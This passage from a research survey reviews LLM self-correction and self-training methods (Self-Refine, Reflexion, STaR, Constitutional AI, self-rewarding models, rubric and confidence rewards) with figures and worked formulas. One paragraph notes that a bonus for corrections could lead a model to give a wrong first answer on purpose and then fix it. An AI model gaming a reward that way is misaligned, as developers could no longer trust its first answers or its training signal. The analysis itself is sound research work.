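2. A second prompt asks it for feedback on that answer. Examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a specific passage and proposes a concrete change.
3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the answer, with all earlier versions and comments in view.
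4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answer meets a stopping condition, for at most four rounds.

In one case, a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model commented that this was slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, then rewrote the program to use it.

Across seven tasks, Self-Refine improved the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average. When GPT-4 had to fit 20 to 30 given words into a sentence, its score rose from 15% to 45%. But its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT found no problem with 94% of the mathematics answers, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions in mathematics and coding and found that 94% failed because the feedback either put the mistake in the wrong place or proposed the wrong fix.

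In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model carry lessons from one attempt to the next. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the last one to three reflections in the model's context. For example, an agent in a simulated house had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and then failed to use the lamp. In its reflection, it wrote that it should find the lamp first, and it succeeded on the second attempt.

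The evaluator varied from one experiment to another, and so did the amount of outside information.

| Experiment | Source of the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, mathematics | The model | GPT-4 rises from 92.9% to 93.1% |
| Self-Refine, mathematics with outside help | An outside source identifies wrong answers | Gains of more than 5 points |
| Reflexion, household tasks | The simulated house and a hand-written rule | Agent completes 130 of 134 tasks |
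| Reflexion, questions about Wikipedia articles | An answer key | GPT-4 rises from 68% to 80% |
| Reflexion, Python programs (HumanEval) | Tests that the model writes and a computer runs | GPT-4 rises from 80% to 91% |
| Reflexion, hard Rust programs without tests | The model | GPT-4 falls from 60% to 52% |

In the Wikipedia experiment, the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong according to the answer key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. In the last experiment, on Rust problems, it had no tests to use to decide when to stop, and it kept making harmful edits. With tests, it solved 68% of the same problems.

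Running a test shows the model what its program does, but the model also writes the expected result, which can be wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. On that set, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

### Revision without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 on intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises an answer without new outside information. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's further finding that a majority vote among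 independent answers can beat revision when the model produces the same number of answers either way. To be worthwhile, a revision method should therefore do better than fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation.

The wording of the feedback prompt also affects how much revision appears to help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) follows Huang, Chen and colleagues in using generic feedback prompts, because task-specific ones can inflate the results. If the feedback prompt lists requirements that the first prompt left out, the second answer may be better simply because the instructions are clearer.

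These results are for models from 2023. Later studies have found both large gains and large losses, and simple arithmetic shows how both can occur.

### When repairs outweigh damage

Let a be the share of answers that are right before revision. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · h.

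Revision breaks even when the two terms are equal, so (1 − a) · r = a · h. Solving for a gives

break-even accuracy = r / (r + h).

Revision helps a model that starts below this level and hurts one that starts above it.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the counts needed to check this. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, and GSM8K contains the school mathematics problems used in several studies above.

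| | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,270 | 1,319 |
| Right before revision | 2,921 (89.3%) | 230 (17.4%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 122 (35.0%) | 381 (35.0%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 159 (5.4%) | 44 (19.1%) |
| Break-even accuracy | about 87% | about 65% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

For the larger model, the formula gives 0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054, or about −0.011, a loss of about 1.1 percentage points. Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate. The smaller model still gained far more because it had few right answers to lose. With the same two rates but a starting accuracy of 89.3%, it would lose about 13 points.

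The rates change as models improve. A stronger model starts with higher accuracy, but its remaining mistakes are probably harder to repair, which lowers its break-even accuracy. If the larger model's recovery rate fell to 10% while its harm rate stayed the same, its break-even accuracy would drop from about 87% to 65%.

### How often revision hurts

Zhang tested 29 models whose weights anyone can download on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which the model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause.

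The revision instruction also affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same initial BoolQ answers and five different instructions for revising them, ranging from strong encouragement to keep an answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check, and to change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered it least. With stronger encouragement to change answers, the additional changes made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

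An obvious remedy is to revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained classifiers to choose them using features of the first answer, such as its confidence and format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, whereas selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, selective revision scored only 0.6 points higher than revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%.

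For each combination, Zhang then chose whether to keep the first answers, revise them all, or revise selectively. The chosen policy still did worse than keeping the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

The basic counts have other weaknesses. Prompts and answer formats differed between combinations, and Zhang could recheck the original records for only two combinations. In one, OLMo-3-7B had the same accuracy before and after revision because the scoring rule kept its first answers. In the other, about half of the initial reasoning traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the length limit before finishing.

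Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-72B began at 40.9% on GSM8K, while its predecessor had scored 81.7% in the tests by Song and colleagues. The first prompt may have given some models too little room to work out an answer. If so, part of Llama-3.1-8B's gain comes from a second chance to calculate and is little evidence that it can find mistakes.

On Corr2Cause, three models started at exactly 84.77%, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question and that this answer is right 84.77% of the time. If so, Qwen3-Coder's large gain could come partly from switching to the more common answer, without any better reasoning about causes.

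Uncertainty may be a simpler guide to when a model should reconsider. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) measured uncertainty by how widely a model spread its probability over possible next tokens. They report a gain of 8.41 points on MATH-500 when they asked the model to reconsider at high uncertainty. Some of that gain may come simply from having another attempt.

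### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues compared first and revised answers from five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Revision helped most clearly on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true if A is false and B is true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them takes only one pass through the formula.

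| Model | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

Revision made none of Claude Haiku 4.5's right answers wrong here, and it corrected about 74% of the wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it made 38% of the model's right answers wrong and corrected 20% of the wrong ones. The model's break-even accuracy, the starting accuracy at which revision makes no net difference, is therefore about 34% on these questions. Its actual accuracy was 35.0% before revision and 34.5% after.

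Stronger models gained less on BBEH. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice questions, which was not statistically significant, and from 80.9% to 82.3% on the other questions. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.2% to 35.4%, even though it changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones.

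To see which kinds of task gained most from revision, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each type of BBEH task on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. Tasks with easily verified answers tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean identical rankings). So did tasks that required more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. Because language models supplied the ratings, the result partly reflects which tasks the models rate as easy to verify.

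When a task has no clear right answer, a model can revise its answer without a good reason to change it. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can also become less accurate when they revise their answers. Wan and colleagues ran one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. The largest drop was on Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on it fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, even though checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. Song and colleagues found the same problem in some models on sudokus.

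Wan and colleagues propose a different kind of second pass, called Self-Thought, in which the model restates the problem as a template of variables and constraints, then solves it again using the template and its previous answer. Average accuracy rose to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The comparisons with other methods need independent replication, especially since o3-mini's accuracy on Game of 24 fell from 86.7% to zero under one competing method, which looks like a formatting failure.

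### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

A model can correct a mistake without detecting it, because solving the problem again may give a different answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection and correction separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li asked each model whether its wrong answers contained an error, and separately asked it to check and correct them.

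| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

GPT-3.5 detected eight times as large a share of its mistakes as Claude 3 Haiku did, but corrected slightly fewer. A model that detects a mistake therefore can't always correct it.

Li also asked each model to locate its error and then gave it that location as a hint. The hint lowered the correction rate to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. DeepSeek corrected eight of its 30 mistakes with a hint and five without, although Li writes that hints hurt all three models. Tyen and colleagues had earlier found that models can correct errors when told where they are, but the locations in that study were accurate. When a model locates its own error, the hint may point to the wrong step.

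Li suggests that stronger models correct a smaller share of their mistakes because those mistakes are more fundamental, such as misunderstanding the problem. This fits the accounting above, but 30 mistakes from one strong model are too few to establish it. The models are also old, and Li revised only wrong answers, so the experiment does not measure how many right answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

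### How a wrong draft affects the next attempt

A model that corrects some of its wrong answers by revising them might have solved more of those problems by starting again. If it corrects 20% by revising but would solve 50% on a fresh attempt, showing it the old answer has done harm. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this effect in 11 reasoning models on eight tasks.

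The experiment used problems that strong open-weight models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model tried the problems with nothing else in the prompt, and then again with one or two wrong solutions added and an instruction to verify them first. The table shows the results for one wrong solution, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Fresh attempt | One wrong draft in view | Change (percentage points) |
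|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | −14.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | −13.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | −33.1 |

Frontier models of late 2025 lost much less than smaller ones, though Cheng and colleagues tested the frontier models only on sets of 10 to 21 mathematics problems.

Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24 to study what the models took from the drafts. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so they measured how much two solutions differed by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, which suggests that the models reused parts of its reasoning.

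Even when a model was told that the draft was wrong, its accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at cases in which a model had correctly rejected the draft on its own, the Nemotron models did about as well as on a fresh attempt, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Selecting these cases favours the models, since a model may be more likely to reject a draft on problems it understands.

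The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so a draft could mislead a model that had not written it. Moving the review to a new session, as *Cross-Context Review* proposes, would therefore not remove this effect if the model could still see the draft.

Each additional round of revision is another chance to make an answer worse. When GPT-OSS-20B revised its own answers over several rounds, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas majority voting among independent attempts steadily improved accuracy. As explained in the discussion of control theory, an answer that stops changing after many rounds may still be wrong.

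### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to revise well instead of relying on a prompt. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct its answers over several attempts. In this kind of training, the model answers a question and then revises its answer. A program compares the result with a reference answer, and reinforcement learning makes successful sequences more likely. After training, the model can revise without this external signal. A later method, S²R, also rewards parts of the process, so that the model learns to verify its work as well as correct it.

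Fine-tuning a model only on examples that turn wrong answers into right ones may teach it to change every answer, because it never sees a right answer that it should leave alone. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy, and revision corrects 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones, so accuracy stays the same. If fine-tuning raises those rates to 40% and 15%, revision lowers accuracy to 76%.

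The mistakes in the examples may also differ from the model's own, which is a form of the off-policy problem described earlier. Reinforcement learning can avoid both weaknesses by training on the model's own attempts, right and wrong, and withholding the reward whenever a revision changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to discard a draft that the models had judged wrong and start the problem over. This improved accuracy, but the models were still more accurate when they had never seen the draft.

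In reinforcement learning, a reward for the final answer doesn't specifically reward correction, because the model gets the same reward if its first answer is right. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro showed that a model can become more accurate in training without learning to correct itself. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and searched more than a million reasoning traces for changes of strategy partway through. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.6% to 66.4%. But across all the models, such changes appeared in only about 6.3% of traces, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy.

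A developer could add a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. But if the reward is 1 for a right answer left unchanged and 1.5 for a corrected one, the model gets the most reward by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. The developer would then need to reward the first answer separately or limit how far it may change during training.

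## How are a model's verdicts turned into training?

The self-correction training described above still compares a model's final answer with a reference answer. Other methods replace some of that outside information with the model's own reasoning, comments or scores. They differ mainly in how much they replace.

### Keeping reasoning that reaches a known answer

A language model often answers better if it first writes out its reasoning, but worked solutions to train on are expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own. They started with a large set of questions, the correct answers and about ten worked examples, and then repeated four steps:

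1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, with the worked examples in its prompt.
2. A program keeps the reasoning only if the answer is correct.
3. For each question the model got wrong, a new prompt reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
4. Fine-tuning the original model on all the successful reasoning produces the model for the next round.

The training examples from step 3 leave out the revealed answer, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation. Without it, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, so progress stops once it can't solve any new ones.

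The correct answers come from outside the model, but nobody checks the model's reasoning. Suppose a model understands 50 of 100 five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will get about 60 right, and the reasoning for about ten of those will support a lucky guess. Rationalisation may add more reasoning of this kind, because a model that has seen the answer can argue for it without understanding the question.

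The method still worked well on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. It scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, and a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, although it had started below 1% on two-digit sums.

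*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR often makes a model's confidence less accurate. One likely reason is that the model trains only on successes, so its training data includes no examples where it should have been unsure.

### Judging by written principles

The harmfulness of a reply can't be checked against an answer key. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harm with about ten written principles, which a model applied in two stages.

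The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, so it usually complies with harmful requests. For example, it recommends an app when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful about its reply, and then to rewrite it. The rewrite warns that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The model can criticise and revise its reply several times, each time using a principle drawn at random. Fine-tuning then teaches a pre-trained model to give the final version straight away.

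In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, these comparisons train a reward model, here called a preference model. The preference model also learns from human judgements of helpfulness, so AI judgements replace human ones only for harm.

To apply the principles, a model has to recognise what they describe. Bai and colleagues tested this ability with 438 pairs of replies, many chosen to be difficult. Reasoning before choosing made larger models much more accurate, and brought their accuracy close to that of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

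Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than earlier models trained on human labels of harm. Part of this advantage probably arose because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the earlier crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive ones.

The method depends on what the model has already learned about harm. If a model has learned the wrong safe dose for a drug, a principle against dangerous advice won't help, because the model will use the same wrong dose when it criticises its reply.

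### Training with help and answering without it

Rationalisation adds the correct answer to the model's prompt, and the first stage of Constitutional AI adds a criticism. Both additions help the model write better text, and it is then trained to write that text from the original prompt alone. This is a form of self-distillation, in which the model with the added information is the teacher and the same model without it is the student.

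The teacher doesn't have to write a complete answer for the student to copy. A program can instead compare the probabilities that the two assign to each possible next token, and train the student to reduce

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, feedback)).

Suppose the model is multiplying 17 by 24 and has to carry a digit. It gives the right next digit a probability of 60%, or 95% if its prompt also contains the comment "remember to carry". Training moves the probability without the comment from 60% towards 95%. A single reward for the whole answer wouldn't show which step needed to change.

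The quality of the feedback limits what the student can learn. An error message from a failed test gives the model information that wasn't in its first attempt. A comment that the model wrote itself adds no outside information, and if it contains the wrong answer 388, the teacher will favour 388 too.

### One model in every role

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B both to answer requests and to judge answers, instead of using a separate preference model. Each round of training could therefore change how the model judged answers as well as how it wrote them.

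The training data began with 3,200 answers written by people. The examples for teaching the model to judge came from requests for which people had ranked several answers without explaining why. A fine-tuned version of the model wrote a short justification and a score out of five for each answer, and a program kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking. STaR filters in the same way, but uses an answer key instead of human rankings. After training on the 1,630 examples that remained, the model agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time, up from 65.1%.

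In each self-rewarding round, the model wrote four answers to a new request and scored each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The loop relied on other models as well as human data. A separate model wrote the new requests, and Claude 2's comparisons of versions saved during training were used to decide when to stop.

| Llama 2 70B | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K | Natural Questions (trivia) |
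|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| After two | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 decided the wins in the first column. Three of the paper's authors, who did not know which model had written which answer, also favoured the later models on a sample of 50 requests. But the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher. Accuracy fell slightly in the last two columns, which are scored against an answer key. The training requests included little mathematics, so this drop doesn't show that self-rewarding harms reasoning in general. The results do suggest that the model learned to present its knowledge better without gaining more.

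The evaluator improved, but 13.6 points of its gain came from human rankings and only three from the two self-rewarding rounds. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the scoring instructions. Before the model was trained to judge, using a different five-point scale lowered its agreement with people from 65.1% to 26.6%. The guarantees that Fu and colleagues prove for self-rewarding do not cover written scores like these, because their proofs define the reward as the answer's log-probability.

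According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), most work of this kind still focuses on improving the answers rather than the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes one exception, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements. The paper proposes scoring each step of a solution separately, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics. This can show where a solution goes wrong, but only if the model scores the faulty step correctly.

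### How much does a model lose without correct labels?

When answers can be checked automatically, developers increasingly use those checks as the reward. Qi and colleagues cite the reports on Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as examples. Their own study, conducted at Google, measures how much performance a model loses when it supplies every label itself (a closed loop) instead of training on correct labels (oracle supervision).

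Most of the experiments use Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Anna would be one too, but then her statement would be false. Ben must therefore be a knave and Anna a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations, from four with two people to 256 with eight.

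In the basic version, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each solution 16 times. With a vote threshold of 0.6, a solution counts as right if the model judges it right at least ten times, and as wrong if the model judges it right at most six times. The program discards the solutions in between, then pairs right ones with wrong ones for DPO. A higher threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer examples to train on.

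Unless the table says otherwise, Gemma 3 4B trained on puzzles with two or three people. The tests had two to eight.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with the model's labels | 40.7% |
| One round with the model's comments and revisions | 42.2% |
| Three rounds with the model's labels | 44.1% |
| The model's labels on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 44.8% |
| One round with correct labels | 46.6% |
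| One round with the model's labels, then one with correct labels | 53.2% |
| Correct labels on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues compare every closed-loop version with the best oracle result and report a gap of about 8 to 13 points. When the closed-loop and oracle versions follow the same training schedule, the gap is 5.9 points for one round and 8.5 points for two stages. In both cases, the model's own labels produced about 62% of the improvement that correct labels did.

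Even the 44.8% may slightly overstate how well the closed loop works, because it is the best result from four thresholds in the second stage. The others gave between 40.1% and 43.7%, and a developer without an answer key would not know which threshold to choose.

Using correct labels in the final round raised accuracy substantially. After two rounds with its own labels, the model reached 52.6% accuracy if the third round used correct labels, but 40.4% to 44.1%, depending on the threshold, if it labelled that round too. In the two-stage version, correct labels in the second stage brought accuracy to 53.3%, whichever labels the first stage used. The opposite order helped much less, since adding a second stage with the model's own labels after a first stage with correct ones moved accuracy from 46.6% to between 45.4% and 48.0%. If this pattern holds for other tasks, developers with few correct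 labels should save them for the end.

The smallest model barely benefited from its own labels. Gemma 3 1B rose from 7.8% to 8.4% with the best threshold and got worse with the other three, although correct labels raised it to 12.5%. Qi and colleagues tested both models as evaluators on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions:

| Evaluator | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
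| Gemma 3 1B | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 1B after one round | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B after one round | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

If the verdicts are independent, the 1B model would prefer the right solution in about 52% of the preference pairs that contain one right and one wrong solution, hardly better than chance. The 4B model would do so in about 60%, and in about 88% after one round of training. A weak evaluator can therefore be enough to start with, and training can improve it. But the gains shrank even as the labels improved, from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third.

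In the version with revisions, the model comments on a solution it judges wrong and tries again, up to four times. The rejected solution and the accepted revision then form a preference pair. In a check of 100 solutions from the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 of 41 wrong answers but made 12 of 59 right answers wrong. For the 1B model, revision made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

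Revision worked best for Gemma 3 12B, which rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct labels. But those labels covered only the model's first solutions. Combining correct labels with revision might have raised the score further, so the result doesn't show that a 12-billion-parameter model no longer needs correct labels.

Much of the improvement seems to be sharpening, meaning that the 4B model became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve. Over three rounds, its chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

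The results also depend on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% on the puzzles when trained on its own labels and to 30.6% when trained on correct ones, so its own labels produced only about 16% of the gain from correct labels. After training on its own verdicts for 20,000 samples from a general reasoning collection, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Doubling the number of samples brought little further improvement and slightly lowered some scores.

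Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably judge open-ended solutions. However, many of the training problems have no checkable answer, so the researchers couldn't measure how many labels were wrong or train a version on correct labels for comparison. The training problems may also have differed too much from the tests.

### Rewards from a checklist

Open-ended work such as fiction has no correct labels. One way to train on it is to give an evaluator a rubric, or checklist of criteria, and use its score as the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. Rubrics as Rewards often uses a larger model to apply the checklist. In Compute as Teacher, the model combines several of its answers into one reference answer, writes a rubric from it, and rewards answers that meet the criteria. EvoLM trains the rubrics along with the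 model. A model that both writes the rubric and judges by it may leave out whatever its own answers tend to lack.

In Motwani and colleagues' own method, people write the rubric and the model applies it. The researchers used this method to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the evaluator. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and the evaluator compared every pair on one criterion at a time. A story that beat five of the other seven received a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Every win for one story is a loss for another, so the average reward is always one half, and a lenient evaluator can't raise it.

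Training began with one criterion, whether the story fitted the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13. The newest criterion had half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. In trials with a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to stop the model from improving on the old one at the expense of everything else.

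Motwani and colleagues also give a useful formula for the benefit of choosing the better of two outputs:

gap = D · S.

D is the average difference in quality between two outputs for the same prompt. S is the evaluator's chance of picking the better output minus one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories differ by 0.2 on average, and the evaluator picks the better one 70% of the time regardless of the difference, then D is 0.2, S is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the gap is D × S = 0.04. If the evaluator tends to prefer the worse story, the gap is negative and training makes the stories worse.

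### Can a model judge confirm that the stories improved?

Motwani and colleagues measured this gap using GPT-5.2's preferences as the measure of quality. They had each Qwen3 model write several stories per prompt and choose the one it judged best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with others written for the same prompts. It preferred the chosen stories more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. Their advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

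This shows that Qwen3's preferences partly match GPT-5.2's. It doesn't show that either matches what readers value, because both models might like the same ornate style. The same problem affects the main results, in which model judges compared the trained model's stories with those of the starting model:

| Test and judge | Wins for the trained model | Rubric score before training | Rubric score after |
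|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 73.9% | – | – |
| Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Creative Writing v3, Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.2% | 40.8 | 40.0 |

Three judges from different developers all preferred the trained model in direct comparisons, which makes it less likely that the result reflects one judge's quirks. But Claude scored the trained model's stories slightly lower when it graded each story separately, so even the direction of the change depended on the grading method.

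Human readers provide better evidence. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Their preference was weakest on coherence, at 61.5%. They agreed with each other moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.548, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Training therefore probably improved the stories, and GPT-5.2 probably estimated the size of the improvement fairly well in this case.

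The annotators did not compare different training methods, so the evidence that the gradually expanding rubric helped comes from model judges and is much weaker. On FictionBench, the version trained with pairwise comparisons and the whole rubric from the start won 69.6% of the time, only 4.3 points less than the full method. Each FictionBench result rests on 40 pairs of stories from 20 prompts, so the standard error could be as high as 7 points even if the pairs are independent. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, which reduces the randomness in its verdicts but not the error from having so few stories. On a third writing test, the version without the expanding rubric scored higher, at 82.0 against 80.9.

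The order of the criteria doesn't clearly matter either. Motwani and colleagues planned to teach basic skills before style, but models trained on the criteria in three random orders did as well or better on FictionBench, winning 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of the time. On Creative Writing v3, the same models won 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1% of the time, so one was barely better than the starting model.

Some faults can be detected without judging the quality of the writing. A program that counted repeated phrases gave the starting model a repetition score of 11.5. The score rose to 13.6 after training with one overall rubric score per story, but fell to 7.5 after training with the full method. Some stories from the overall-score version also contained stray non-English text, even though that version's reward had kept rising during training.

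Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to HealthBench, the set of medical conversations described earlier. The model's score rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training with one overall rubric score. But they had drawn the 13 training criteria partly from HealthBench's rubrics, so the model was tested on much the same standard it had trained on. To show that the medical advice had improved in general, they would need doctors to assess it on criteria not used in training.

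## What happens when agreement or confidence is the reward?

Self-rewarding models and rubric graders judge answers explicitly. A developer can instead calculate the reward from the agreement among a model's sampled answers or from its confidence in them, assuming that the model is usually right when either is high. These intrinsic rewards need no answer key. Early in training they often raise accuracy nearly as much as true labels do, but with longer training many models get worse, and some end up answering almost every question wrong.

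### How the rewards work

The majority-vote reward is 1 if a completion's final answer matches the most frequent answer among the samples, and 0 otherwise. It requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. A variant called EMPO groups answers by meaning and rewards each one with its group's share of the samples. If eight answers form groups of five and three, each answer in the larger group gets 0.625 and each answer in the smaller group gets 0.375.

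Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens as it wrote. Suppose a completion has T tokens, and p(t) is the probability of the token chosen at step t. He and colleagues compare four versions:

- Sequence probability: p(1) · p(2) · … · p(T).
- Average log-probability: (1/T) · Σ log p(t).
- Negative entropy: −(1/T) · Σ H(t), where H(t) measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens at step t.
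- Self-certainty: (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ π(t)), where π(t) is the model's distribution at step t and U gives every token the same probability.

These rewards can rank the same samples differently. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to 17 × 24. Five reach the right answer, 408, in 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Two give 388 in five tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The last gives 388 after 300 tokens, mostly one repeated phrase, each with a probability of 0.99. To simplify the entropy calculation, assume the model chooses between only two tokens at every step.

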